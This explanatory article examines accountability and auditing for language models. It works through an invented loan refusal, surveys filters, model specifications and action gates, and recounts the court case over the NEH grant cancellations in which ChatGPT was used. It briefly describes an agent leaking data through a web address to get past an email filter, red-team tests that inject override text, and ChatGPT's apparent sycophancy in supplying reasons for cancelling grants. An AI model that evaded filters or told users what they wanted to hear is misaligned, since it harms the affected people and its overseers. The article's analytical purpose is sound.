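# Auditability and legal accountability for language models in high-stakes uses

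## What does it mean to hold a language model's decision to account?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that produces text in reply to a prompt, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Banks, hospitals, employers, public agencies and police forces now use LLMs to help make or document decisions about people. Many of these uses are high-stakes, meaning they affect a person's rights, health, safety, livelihood or access to essential services. Accountability means that somebody has to answer for such a decision, and auditability means that enough evidence survives for an outsider to check their account of it.

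### From a model to a decision

An LLM is a neural network, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight. During training, software feeds the network examples and adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. The basic training task for an LLM is to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. The model assigns each possible next token a probability given the tokens so far, written P(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}). To write a reply, the software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete.

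No programmer writes the rules by which the model handles a particular topic, so a wrong reply can rarely be traced to a faulty line of code. Unlike a database, which returns nothing when no record matches, an LLM produces text even when it has no basis for an answer. In *LAAF*, a review of 122 studies on accountability for LLMs, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that current assistants do hedge and decline, but object that the tone of a reply doesn't reliably indicate whether it has any support.

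The model is also only one part of what people use. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a "model" as the trained weights and their architecture, and a "system" as the model plus everything else needed to use it, including an interface for inputs and outputs.

In this invented case, a lender uses a loan-assessment product that a software firm has built around another company's LLM. An organisation that develops a model or AI system and supplies it is called a provider. The company that develops the LLM is therefore a provider, and the software firm is the provider of the finished product. The lender, which uses the product in its own work, is the deployer. A woman applies for a loan and uploads her bank statements. The LLM misreads a one-off transfer as the repayment of a gambling debt and recommends refusal. A loan officer accepts the recommendation,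 and the applicant asks why she was refused.

Several parts of the system had a hand in that outcome. Chaturvedi and colleagues match each party in an LLM deployment with the documents through which others can hold it answerable, and for the lender's system the match would look roughly like this:

| Part | In the loan case | Who controls it | Record it could leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | One version of the LLM | The LLM's provider | Model documentation, test reports |
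| System prompt (standing instructions that precede each request) | An instruction to flag signs of financial distress | Software firm, perhaps with the lender | Dated versions of the text, reasons for changes |
| Retrieved documents | The bank statements and the lending policy | Lender | A list of what reached the model |
| Tools | A calculator for income and monthly debts | Software firm | Inputs and results of each call |
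| Settings and filters | How freely the software picks less likely tokens; what it blocks | Software firm and the LLM's provider | Configuration files, application logs |
| Human user | The loan officer | Lender | Review notes, sign-off |

The fault could lie in any row. The model may have misidentified the payee as a betting company, the system prompt may have included an instruction to treat large unexplained transfers as gambling, or the software that turned the statements into text may have lost the line that explained the payment. These parts also change at different times. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) starts from the premise that a system's behaviour depends on the model version, the instructions, the retrieval set-up, the tools and the runtime settings, each of which can change while the source code stays the same. Azarang sensibly adds that identifying the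 code is enough where an organisation fixes all of these and stores them with the code.

A system's parts can also combine badly. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) describe a hypothetical workplace support chatbot. An employee tells it that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a separate service classifies the combined messages as a mental health crisis, and the LLM writes a reply suited to a crisis. The employer receives a formal report, though the employee may only have had a bad afternoon. Anyone who tested only the LLM would have found that it responded appropriately to its input. Neumann and Singh also point out that each organisation usually sees only the components it manages. Publishing the model's weights makes only the model easier to examine.

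*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) calls this limit the "accountability horizon", a term it takes from Cobbe and colleagues. A firm can see little of the supply chain beyond the partners it has contracts with. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains why a business at the end of the chain may not know the risks it is supposed to manage. Suppliers may keep what they know confidential, or may not know that they have created a risk, and some risks appear only when the components run together. The paper concludes that holding one member of the chain responsible for the whole result makes no doctrinal sense. Courts can still assign fault among the parts of a system when they have evidence about them. Sun and colleagues report a Chinese case in which the developers of the AlienChat application were convicted over obscene material. The court placed the fault with the application,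 not the underlying model, because components the developers had added led the model to produce the material.

### Who answers, and to whom

Most of this literature uses a definition of accountability from the study of government. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, an auditor or a parliament. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences, from a fine to a ruined reputation. Some scholars require only reporting and debate, but Bovens also required that consequences be possible, because that possibility distinguishes being held to account from providing information voluntarily.

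In this definition the actor is a person or an organisation. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies a similar test to AI itself and finds that in too many cases people can neither question it nor discuss its answers with it, let alone sanction it. The loan officer could ask the LLM for an explanation and get a fluent one, but the LLM is not obliged to give one and faces no penalty if it is false. *No One to Blame* (2026) follows Wieringa's adaptation of Bovens, in which developers, users and others each explain the system's design, use and results to various forums. Holding a language model's decision to account therefore means making the people and organisations behind the decision answer for it.

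When many people contribute to a decision, it can be hard to tell who should answer for it. Bovens called this the problem of many hands and described several ways for a forum to deal with it. The forum can hold the organisation responsible as a single body, or start with whoever is at the top, who can then hold subordinates responsible. It can pick any member to answer for the whole, which is quick and usually unjust. Or it can judge each individual by what that individual did. Courts and regulators often choose the organisation, because this spares them from working out which employee did what. The loan applicant then doesn't need to learn which engineer wrote the system prompt, but the lender still has to find the fault if it wants to repair it or recover its losses from the software firm.

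A lender may answer to a court, a financial regulator, its own auditors and the press, which apply different standards. This is a matching problem of many eyes. Bovens considered legal accountability the least ambiguous type because courts work from detailed standards in statutes and precedents.

### Evidence, tracing and reasons

Publishing information does not create accountability under Bovens's definition, because there may be no particular person or body that examines it. A lender could post a long description of its LLM online and still leave loan applicants with no one to ask about a decision. Chaturvedi and colleagues call this kind of transparency "publication without consequence."

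Auditability concerns the evidence. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) is about agents, meaning LLM systems that take actions such as sending emails or making payments, but its scheme also fits the loan case. An auditor needs to establish what happened, in what context, whether it complied with the rules, who was responsible, and whether the evidence itself is trustworthy. Failing to establish even one of these makes the verdict unreliable. For example, a complete and orderly log is weak evidence if somebody could have edited it unnoticed.

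Most usefully, Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule π depends on a field that is absent from every relevant entry in a log L, then π(L) = ⊥, meaning "undecidable". Suppose the lender requires an officer to open the bank statements before refusing anyone. The log records that the officer clicked "accept", but has no field for whether he opened the statements, so the auditor cannot tell whether he complied. More entries of the same design would not help, so someone has to anticipate the question and add the field before the decision is made.

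They also assert that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This is nearly true by definition, because they define accountability as an auditor's ability to determine compliance and assign responsibility. The claim is too strong under Bovens's wider definition, because a forum could penalize a lender for refusing a loan even if the lender could not reconstruct the decision. But the forum could not find out whether the refusal was justified. Accountability could equally fail if the lender kept excellent records but nobody had the power to demand them.

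Traceability is narrower than auditability and has several meanings. An engineering standard that Azarang quotes defines it as the degree to which one can establish relationships between things such as requirements, system elements and tests. *Outlining Traceability* (2021) uses a broader definition that covers how a system worked, how its makers created it and for what purpose. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) use the term to mean the ability to reconstruct which components, settings and human decisions produced a system's behaviour at a given time. They propose keeping a time-ordered record to make this possible.

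Levinson and Feldman (2026), in *From Performance to Purpose*, use the same word differently, to describe whether a reply links its claims to sources and displays a readable rationale. The difference matters in a dispute. The LLM's memo on the applicant might meet Levinson and Feldman's criteria by citing the exact line of her bank statement and setting out its reasoning step by step, but the lender might still not know which version of the system prompt was running that day.

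An accurate explanation of why an input led to an output does not necessarily justify the output. "The model associated the payee's name with betting" would explain the loan refusal, but would also show that the refusal rested on a mistake. Azarang separates tracing from justifiability, which is whether the evidence available at the time warranted the step taken. He writes about software releases, but the distinction also applies to loans, where a refusal can be traceable but unjustified.

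### Three levels of audit, and the single case

An audit is a systematic, independent process of gathering and evaluating evidence about an organisation or system and reporting the result to those concerned. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) proposes auditing LLMs at three levels, with the findings at each level informing the audits at the others.

A governance audit examines the procedures, division of responsibilities and risk management of the company that develops the model. It requires the deepest access, including access to documents, staff and training data. A model audit tests properties of the LLM such as performance, robustness and truthfulness before anyone builds the model into a product. It requires direct access to the model and its training data. An application audit examines a product built on the LLM. Auditors check whether the product's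 purpose is lawful and fits the model's known limits, and how the product affects people over time. They can often do this from inputs and outputs alone.

Mökander and colleagues also distinguish compliance audits, which compare a system with a fixed standard, from risk audits, which ask open-ended questions about what could go wrong. In 2023, they argued that compliance audits alone would not give enough assurance for LLMs, partly because settled standards did not yet exist. That reason is somewhat weaker now that the EU has adopted its AI Act. Their other reason, that one model can serve thousands of purposes and no sector's rules cover them all, still holds.

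The lender's system could pass audits at all three levels and the applicant would be no better off. Mökander and colleagues say that a model audit should judge overall truthfulness rather than the truth of an individual statement. TruthfulQA, one test they mention, produces a percentage score from 817 questions in 38 subject areas, and they warn that a high score does not guarantee truthful answers in a specialised field. An application audit comes closer to the applicant's case, but it could find that the product labels 98 per cent of bank transactions correctly without showing her that her transfer is in the other 2 per cent.

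Lawmakers, courts and researchers now demand granular evidence, meaning evidence about a particular decision and the applicant, statements, system version and officer involved in it. They also want the evidence to be legally grounded, so that someone can judge the decision against a rule that a court or regulator can enforce, such as the US requirement that lenders give refused applicants specific reasons. Neither a provider's own usage policy nor a general commitment to fairness is such a rule.

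A regulator who reads only one applicant's file, however detailed, might miss discrimination, because it often shows only in the pattern across many applicants. Software also cannot check a log against every legal rule. Nian and colleagues confine their proof to rules with a clear structure, such as "this action requires prior approval". People must judge whether a lender's stated reason was specific enough, and lawyers may disagree.

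### What each party would ask about the refusal

- The applicant would ask what the lender held against her. Which transaction was it, and what did the lender take it to be? Can she correct the mistake, and will a person look at the application again?
- The bank's auditor would ask which versions of the model, system prompt and settings were in use that day, and whether every page of the statements reached the model. Who approved the product for this task? Did the officer open the statements, and did he have the time and authority to disagree? How many other customers' transfers has the system labelled the same way?
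- A regulator would ask whether the reasons in the refusal letter were the ones that in fact led to the refusal. Did the lender test the product on real statements before relying on it? Do errors of this kind fall more heavily on some groups of applicants? Could anyone have altered the records since?
- A judge would ask which legal rule governed the refusal, whether the lender broke it, and whether the software firm or the LLM's provider shares the liability. The judge may also have to decide whether the mistake made any difference. That means working out what would have happened had the system read the transfer correctly, and the original log, however complete, records only what happened when it did not.

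## How do content filters and behavioural guidelines work, and what can they not show?

Suppose the lender's product had all the usual safeguards when it refused the applicant. A content filter, a program that blocks text it scores as harmful, checked the LLM's input and output. The provider had trained the LLM to follow behavioural guidelines, which are general rules for how a model should act, and the software firm had added more rules in the system prompt. The refusal letter could still have gone out, because a text can satisfy all of these safeguards and still contain a false statement about the applicant's bank account.

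### How a filter decides

Most filters are classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort inputs into categories. The classifier gives a text x a score s(x), usually between 0 and 1, for how likely the text is to be harmful, and the filter blocks the text when s(x) exceeds a threshold t. Llama Guard, which Meta released in 2023, used an LLM as the classifier. Given a prompt containing a list of hazard categories and the conversation to check, the model output "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the categories violated. The probability it assigned to "unsafe" served as the score. A deployer could change the list of categories without retraining the model.

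Raising a filter's threshold blocks less harmless text but lets more harmful text through. If a chatbot writes a million replies, of which a thousand are harmful, a filter with a low threshold might catch 950 of the harmful replies and wrongly block 1 per cent of the harmless ones. That makes 9,990 wrongful blocks, more than ten for each harmful reply it catches. With a higher threshold, the filter might wrongly block only 0.1 per cent of the harmless replies, or 999, but catch only 800 of the harmful ones.

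Current products let the customer decide much of what is blocked. Google's *Safety and content filters*, which covers its Gemini models on Google Cloud, lists four adjustable categories: hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. In each category, the filter scores a reply for the probability that it is harmful and for how severe the harm would be. It sorts both scores into negligible, low, medium and high, and the customer chooses the level at which blocking begins.

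Google's separate interface for developers blocks content based only on the probability that it is unsafe, regardless of severity. Google's *Safety settings* gives an example in which "The robot punched me" might have a higher probability of being unsafe, though a reader might find "The robot slashed me up" more severe.

Google Cloud's sample code includes an example of wrongful blocking, perhaps by accident. The code instructs Gemini to be as mean as possible and list five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe. At the strictest threshold, the filter blocks the reply as harassment, with a probability score of 0.72. Google defines harassment as comments that target another individual, so remarks addressed to the universe do not qualify.

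Google's adjustable content filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models. Google justifies this by citing the models' own safety. Customers cannot turn off its blocks on content that endangers children. Microsoft's filters are on by default and block violent, hateful, sexual and self-harm content of medium severity or higher, according to the 2025 version of *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry*.

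That default could inconvenience a lender. Varshney (2025), a Microsoft moderator answering a customer on the company's support forum, explained that it can block legitimate inputs, especially text with personal information. Bank statements are full of such information. One forum answer doesn't show how often this happens, and Google's settings page gives no error rates, so a lender would have to test a filter on its own documents.

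### A polite letter with a false fact

The applicant's letter might read: "Thank you for applying. We are sorry that we cannot offer you a loan, because your bank statements show the repayment of a gambling debt." With Google Cloud's filters on, the record would probably show negligible scores in all four categories and a code meaning that the reply ended naturally. A Microsoft record would contain much the same information, since Microsoft's *Content filtering annotations* lists the category, the severity level and whether the filter acted. With Google Cloud's filters at their default setting, the record would contain no scores.

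A judge could learn from such a record that the letter was not abusive, which was not in dispute, but not whether the transfer repaid a gambling debt, whether that was why the lender refused her, or whether the loan officer opened the statements. The scores also would not help the judge decide whether the stated reason is specific enough for the law, or whether the lender refuses one group of applicants more often than another on similar facts.

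Changing the threshold wouldn't help. If the lender sent the same letter to a man who really had repaid a gambling debt, both letters would get the same score, because the filter computes s(x) from the text alone. Any threshold that blocks the false letter would also block the true one. A check would need the bank statements as well to tell them apart.

Some products, such as Microsoft's groundedness detection, check whether a reply is supported by documents the user has supplied. If the statements show only a transfer to a private person, this check might well catch the gambling claim, so a lender has good reason to try it. But it doesn't verify the documents themselves. If an old credit file listed the gambling debt by mistake, the letter would match its source and pass.

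Filters also leave a poor record of their own mistakes. When Google Cloud's filter blocks a reply, it empties the field that would have held the text. Google's sample record shows a blocked reply with a 0.95 probability of being dangerous, but the customer can't read the reply to check whether the filter was right. An auditor can at least identify the version of the adjustable filter from the model version, because Google doesn't update that filter for a model version it has already released.

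### Guidelines, from ratings to constitutions

Behavioural guidelines act earlier, on the model itself. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, called the reward model, learns to give each reply a number r that predicts those choices. In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer reply a to reply b for prompt x is

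P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x,a) − r(x,b)))

A reward gap of 2 therefore predicts that reply a will win about 88 per cent of comparisons. Further training adjusts the LLM to produce replies with higher rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters can only reward what they can see. A rater comparing two refusal letters would probably pick the clearer and kinder one, but couldn't mark a letter down for being false without seeing the bank statements. *The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) states that RLHF makes some texts less probable but doesn't make any impossible.

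Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, replaces many of the human ratings with written principles. The model drafts a reply, criticises the draft against a principle and revises it, and training on the revisions teaches it to write that way from the start. A model, rather than human raters, then compares pairs of replies in light of the principles. Outsiders can read a list of principles more easily than thousands of ratings. But the same model writes and criticises the draft, so if it misread the transfer the first time, it may well do so again.

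Providers now publish longer statements of intended behaviour, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* dates the latest update to 18 August 2026 and mentions new guidance on handling false or unsupported premises. The Model Spec ranks instructions by authority, from OpenAI's unbreakable rules, through system, developer and user instructions, to guidelines that the context can override. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the unbreakable rules are mostly prohibitions, such as a ban on helping to build a bomb. Truthfulness is a default that only an explicit instruction can override.

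In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) generally prefer good judgement to strict rules for Anthropic's model Claude, arguing that judgement copes better with unforeseen situations. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reported that the company uses the document directly in training, to produce synthetic examples and to rank replies. Askell and colleagues admit that relying on judgement sacrifices some "predictability, transparency, and evaluability", and that clear rules make violations easier to identify. They say rules make most sense where errors are serious enough for predictability to become critical. A loan refusal arguably fits that description, so by the same reasoning a lender would need firm rules of its own.

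The applicant has little standing under either document. Claude should give weight to instructions from operators, who build products on it, and from users, but with third parties it need only consider their interests. The applicant is a third party, because the lender is the operator and the loan officer is the user. The rules also serve the company that writes them. One of the three goals in the October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is to protect OpenAI from legal and reputational harm.

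### Whether models follow the rules

OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. Training can lag behind changes to the Spec and cannot cover every situation. A model also sometimes learns the right answer for the wrong reason, so it behaves differently in a new setting.

In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) measured how closely OpenAI's models follow the company's Model Spec. They wrote 596 short test conversations covering 225 clauses. Another LLM graded each reply five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counted as compliant. Compliance rose from 72 per cent for GPT-4o to 89 per cent for GPT-5 Thinking, and was 87 per cent for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute figures too seriously, because they didn't weight the prompts by importance or by how often such cases occur.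 The prompts were also simple and everyday, and none were designed to trick the model.

*SpecEval* (2025), an outside audit of 16 older models, found that the best Anthropic model averaged 84 per cent adherence to Anthropic's constitution and the best OpenAI model averaged 79 per cent adherence to OpenAI's rules. The OpenAI model scored lower on some important points, including how to handle regulated advice. Like a TruthfulQA score, these averages can't show whether the sentence on gambling in the applicant's letter is true.

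In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan argues that a published specification is of little use without evidence that the model follows it. He proposes that providers report test results for every listed behaviour, monitor models after release and document serious violations. He also recognises that a provider that must prove adherence might make its rules vaguer or leave out the difficult ones. He suggests that specifications from companies further down the supply chain could be more useful than the original provider's, since those companies know their own field. The lender's software firm, for instance, could specify how to treat an unexplained transfer.

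The firm would probably put that rule in the system prompt, where it is easy to write and read. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) reviewed 287 papers on what such instructions achieve and found contradictory claims. Some studies report that stated values reduce unsafe replies. Others report that models fail to follow instructions in long conversations, or follow a low-ranking instruction more reliably than a high-ranking one. US procurement guidance and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models both treat the text of a system prompt as useful evidence, and Neumann and colleagues fear that this creates a "false sense of control". A rule such as "never infer gambling from an unexplained transfer" would prove what the software firm intended, but not whether the LLM followed the rule in a particular case.

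### More granular guidelines

Mohan, Nambiar and Janardhan (2026), in *Design Behaviour Codes (DBCs)*, try to make guidelines specific enough to check. Their system prompt contains 150 numbered controls, each with an objective, a description of compliant behaviour and a measure of success. They link controls to legal provisions and industry standards. For example, they link the controls on invented facts and overconfidence to Article 13 of the EU AI Act, on transparency, and the one on demographic bias to Article 10, on data governance.

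In a test of the controls, an LLM played an attacker and tried to provoke bad behaviour in 30 risk areas, using five methods such as role play and posing as an authority. Three other LLMs judged the replies. The models behaved badly in 7.19 per cent of cases with no system prompt, 7.15 per cent with a generic instruction to be safe, factual and polite, and 4.55 per cent with the 150 controls. When the attacker inserted text meant to override the controls, the figure rose only to 4.83 per cent.

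The specific controls clearly worked better than the generic instruction in this test, but results worsened in a few areas, including the handling of typing errors. Mohan and colleagues have not yet checked the LLM judges against human judges, and they note that the LLM judges may give higher scores to text written in the style of the controls.

The judges also marked the replies out of 10 for compliance with the EU AI Act, but these scores deserve less trust. The average rose from 7.82 without any system prompt to 8.50 with the controls. Mohan and colleagues treat 7.0 as acceptable, so an LLM with no rules, records or human supervisor would already pass. Much of the Act concerns what organisations must do, such as managing risk and documenting a system, and a judge can't assess that from a reply.

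Even so, linking a control to an article is useful because an auditor has to know which rule is at issue before looking for evidence. The applicant's auditor would find a control against invented facts and a record that it was in the prompt, but would still have to find out whether the gambling debt was invented.

### The case for controlling actions

McCann, who works at the software company Mashin, thinks that governing an AI system through what it writes is a structural mistake once the system can act. He distinguishes the effects a system can produce, such as sending an email or changing a database, from the effects its safeguards cover. Different teams define these two sets, and the sets stop matching over time. Some effects then have no safeguard, and some safeguards cover effects the system can't produce.

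He gives the example of an agent that can send emails, query a database and browse the web. A filter checks outgoing emails for sensitive data. The agent puts the data into a web address and opens it in the browser, so the data leaves without passing through the filter.

McCann then argues from Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation, that adding filters can never close the gap completely. By this theorem, if a property depends only on the function a program computes, and some programs have the property while others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property.

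To see why the theorem is plausible, suppose someone takes a program that only calculates and adds a final line that emails customer data to a stranger. The new program breaks the privacy policy if and only if the original finishes. A perfect policy checker could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

McCann's solution is to check a program's requests to act rather than the program itself. Programs may calculate freely, but to do anything else they must submit a structured request that names the action, the requester and the details. A single gate compares the request with a list of permissions, then carries it out or refuses. The gate never has to predict what a program will do, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply, and each request leaves a record. In a companion paper, McCann proved properties of this design in 454 theorems, which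 the proof assistant Rocq checked. The gate adds almost no delay. Actions took a median of 0.23 milliseconds with it and 0.24 without it.

Rice's theorem holds, but it limits filters less than McCann's attack on them might suggest. It concerns perfect verdicts on all possible programs, whereas a filter judges one finite text at a time. McCann accepts this and then argues instead that nobody can formally define "harmful" for ordinary language. That may well be true, but it doesn't follow from Rice's theorem, and courts apply undefined words such as "reasonable" every day. He also grants that the problem may become decidable if an agent can use only a restricted language.

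A filter can be adequate for a narrow task. For example, software can find most card numbers in a letter by their length and a simple checksum. The lender can determine whether it finds enough of them by measuring its error rates, but not from any theorem about arbitrary programs.

McCann calculates that if a monitor covers 99 per cent of the ways a system can act, the chance of at least one unmonitored action after n actions is 1 − 0.99^n, or 63 per cent after 100. This assumes that each action independently has a 1 per cent chance of being unmonitored. But a loan product that only takes monitored actions has no such risk, and an attacker who knows which actions are unmonitored can use one on the first attempt.

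Controlling an action also doesn't make it lawful. Suppose the lender's product needs the gate's authorisation to send a refusal letter. The gate confirms that an authorised loan officer has approved the letter, and sends it. The gambling debt is still fictitious, even though everyone followed the procedure and the log is complete. McCann acknowledges that a system with a bad policy "faithfully executes the bad policy", and leaves the choice of policy to human judgement.

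A gate can enforce some legal requirements, for instance by rejecting any refusal letter with an empty field for reasons, but it can't establish that the reason given is true. In the loan case, the LLM only put a recommendation on a screen. If the officer then typed the refusal himself, no request would have reached the gate.

### What filters prevent, and how the approaches fit together

Filters have an advantage over later investigations because they act before the harm. Once somebody has instructions for making a weapon, or a stranger has seen a customer's account details, an audit can establish who was at fault but can't take the information back. Filters and trained behaviour also work on millions of replies without waiting for a complaint, which matters because many victims never learn that they have grounds for one.

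In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling AI systems while they run, and found that commercial technology already exists for 15 of them. He cautions that this finding assumes that deployers cooperate and users have low to medium skill.

The lender can combine these approaches. It could use a filter to stop leaks of personal data, a groundedness check to compare each letter with the bank statements, and a gate to hold every refusal until an officer approves it. It could keep the statements, the system version and the officer's reasons in a time-ordered audit trail. The trail can also include filter scores, which Microsoft can return even when a customer has turned off blocking. McCann likewise describes control over text and control over actions as complementary. But only the approach in the last column of this comparison starts from a rule that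 the applicant can enforce.

| | Content filter | Behavioural guidelines | Gate on actions | Legal audit of a single case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit judged | One prompt or reply | A model's general conduct | One requested action | One decision about one person |
| Source of the rule | Provider's categories, deployer's threshold | Provider's specification, deployer's system prompt | Deployer's permissions | Statute, regulation or precedent |
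| Timing | Before or after the model replies | During training and while the model writes | Before the action | Usually afterwards, from records made at the time |
| Evidence left | Scores and block codes, or nothing if off | Published rules and average test results | Log of requests and approvals | Inputs, versions, reasons and human review |
| Who can challenge | Mainly the deployer | Anyone can object, but the author of the rules decides | Deployer and its auditors | Applicant, regulator or court, within their legal powers |
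| Remedy | Release the text or change the threshold | Rewrite the rule or retrain the model | Refuse the action or change permissions | Correct the fact, reconsider the loan, compensate or penalise |

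## Why did demands for records and legal grounds grow?

The refused loan is an invented case, but real disputes over LLMs have taken a similar course. In March 2025, staff of the US government's cost-cutting unit used ChatGPT to help choose which humanities grants to cancel, and they cancelled more than 1,400 at the start of April. By then, some American police officers were filing reports that an LLM had drafted from body-camera audio. A content filter would have had little reason to block the text in either case, because it was civil and on topic. Judging whether the decisions were legal required knowing who had decided what, and on which facts, and this was hard to find out.

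### How ChatGPT helped to cancel the grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that gives grants to scholars and to institutions such as libraries and archives. Under the process Congress set, experts assess each application, an advisory council reviews it, and the agency's chairperson makes the final decision. For many grants, the chairperson may later stop the money only after finding that the recipient has substantially failed to meet the grant's purposes or the criteria in the statute.

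In March 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump had set up to cut federal spending, brought in a different procedure. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2026) reconstructed it in a ruling by Judge Colleen McMahon on 7 May 2026. Two DOGE staff members, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, ran the review, which combined these steps:

1. NEH employees rated grants low, medium, high or "N/A" for their involvement in diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), a label for policies meant to help under-represented groups.
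2. Fox gave ChatGPT a short description of each grant from a spreadsheet, with no other context, and asked whether the project related "at all to DEI". ChatGPT answered yes or no and added a brief explanation.
3. Fox put these answers into the final spreadsheets, where each grant had a "Yes" or "No" and a "DEI Rationale", and combined them with the NEH employees' ratings.
4. DOGE presented the lists to Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairperson, without telling him how it had produced the rationales.
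5. DOGE staff wrote the termination notices, typed McDonald's signature at the bottom and sent them from an email address outside the agency.

Besides using ChatGPT, DOGE staff searched the grant descriptions for words such as "Tribal", "Immigrant" and "Gay", but ran no similar searches for "white" or "heterosexual", according to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. About 1,477 grants were on the final lists for cancellation. DOGE spared only about 40 of the grants made under President Biden, and most of the projects on its "To Keep" list were archival, such as the papers of George Washington.

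One of the cancelled projects was a history of how American cities came to use so much plastic. ChatGPT answered yes, explained that the plastics industry had influenced municipal officials, and added the tag "#DEI" without connecting that influence to DEI. It also answered yes for a study of the Chinese government's persecution of the Uyghurs and for a book about American women in Paris, apparently because the first concerned an ethnic group and the second women. Fox and Cavanaugh admitted that they had never read the book's proposal. *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* (Collins, 2026) mentions that an anthology of short fiction by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union received the same label.

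McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests that the two men wanted reasons to cancel grants, and had supplied them. That is plausible, since LLMs often give users the answers they seem to want. But the wording of the question alone could explain many of the answers. Almost any study of a minority relates to diversity "at all", so a careful human reader might also have answered yes about the Uyghurs. The plastics answer is harder to explain by the wording.

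McDonald was the only person involved whom Congress had authorised to end grants, and he noticed some of the bad reasoning. On 1 April he emailed Fox that DOGE should leave a project alone if its rationale showed no DEI component. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected the advice. When lawyers later showed McDonald individual rationales, he disowned several. One concerned a plan to digitise flap books, which have paper parts that the reader lifts, so that the flaps would still work on a screen. ChatGPT's rationale described the project as "promoting inclusivity in digitization efforts", and McDonald said this mischaracterised the grant.

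The version of the notice reproduced in the ruling included none of these rationales. DOGE told recipients that their grants no longer served the agency's priorities, and cited the President's agenda and an order to shrink the federal bureaucracy. It also said they had materially failed to comply with their grant agreements, but named no failure, and warned that the NEH might audit them. A historian reading this notice would not have known to argue that plastic has nothing to do with DEI.

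### Why the court did not separate the government from its tool

The government's lawyers argued that the cuts lawfully carried out the President's policies on DEI and spending. They also argued that ChatGPT was merely an "intermediary step" and that if anyone had sorted the grants by viewpoint, the software had. SDNY Blog, which follows the court, quotes McMahon as saying this reminded her of a comedian's character who excused herself with "The devil made me do it." McMahon rejected the argument, writing that "there is no distinction to be drawn here between the Government and ChatGPT."

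The judge rejected the argument because DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt and chosen the criterion, and nobody had meaningfully reviewed whether the answers made sense. These were things people did or failed to do, so the court could judge them without deciding what ChatGPT understood or intended. In Bovens's terms, the court was the forum and the government was the actor. If the argument had succeeded, an agency could have escaped a constitutional limit by asking software a forbidden question and acting on the answer.

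McMahon's ruling rested on law that is not specific to AI. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by cancelling grants for the views it associated with them, and that it had also violated the Fifth Amendment's equal protection guarantee. She also held that DOGE had acted *ultra vires*, or without legal authority, because no statute allowed it to terminate the NEH's grants. All of these objections would have applied if Fox had written the same rationales by hand and cancelled the same grants. DOGE's use of ChatGPT mattered as evidence of how it had selected them.

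The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the plaintiffs, reported that the 143-page ruling declared the terminations "unlawful, unconstitutional, ultra vires, and without legal effect" (ACLS, 2026). McMahon also permanently barred the government from carrying them out. The government appealed on 6 July 2026. That month, ACLS urged its members to keep filing for reinstatement because the government had to obey the ruling during the appeal (ACLS, 2026). The case is now before the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, which could still reject some or all of McMahon's reasoning.

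### An accidental audit trail

The government first gave the court 27 documents as the complete administrative record of DOGE's decisions to terminate grants. An administrative record is the material an agency considered when it made a decision, and courts normally review the agency's action on that record. In December 2025, McMahon found that these documents contained "no contemporaneous explanation of how grants were selected for termination" and did not show who had applied the criteria or what information they had reviewed. She ordered the government to produce more.

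The government produced its records slowly. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Case*, a running history of the lawsuit, the plaintiffs accused the government of refusing to search DOGE's records at all. When the government missed a deadline in February 2026, McMahon wrote on the plaintiffs' motion, "I am quite tired of your discovery disputes", and told it to produce the documents by Monday, holiday or not. Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand evidence from the other. It includes depositions, where lawyers question witnesses under oath before any trial.

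What came out was enough to reconstruct most of the process. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York relied on evidence of this kind:

| Question about the decision | Evidence that helped to settle it | Why the evidence existed |
|---|---|---|
| Why was this grant on the list? | Spreadsheets with ChatGPT's answer for each grant | DOGE used them as working lists |
| Did the staff read the proposal? | Depositions of Fox and Cavanaugh | The plaintiffs' lawyers asked |
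| Who took the decision? | McDonald's email to Fox, with the words "it's your decision" | McDonald was trying to save some grants |
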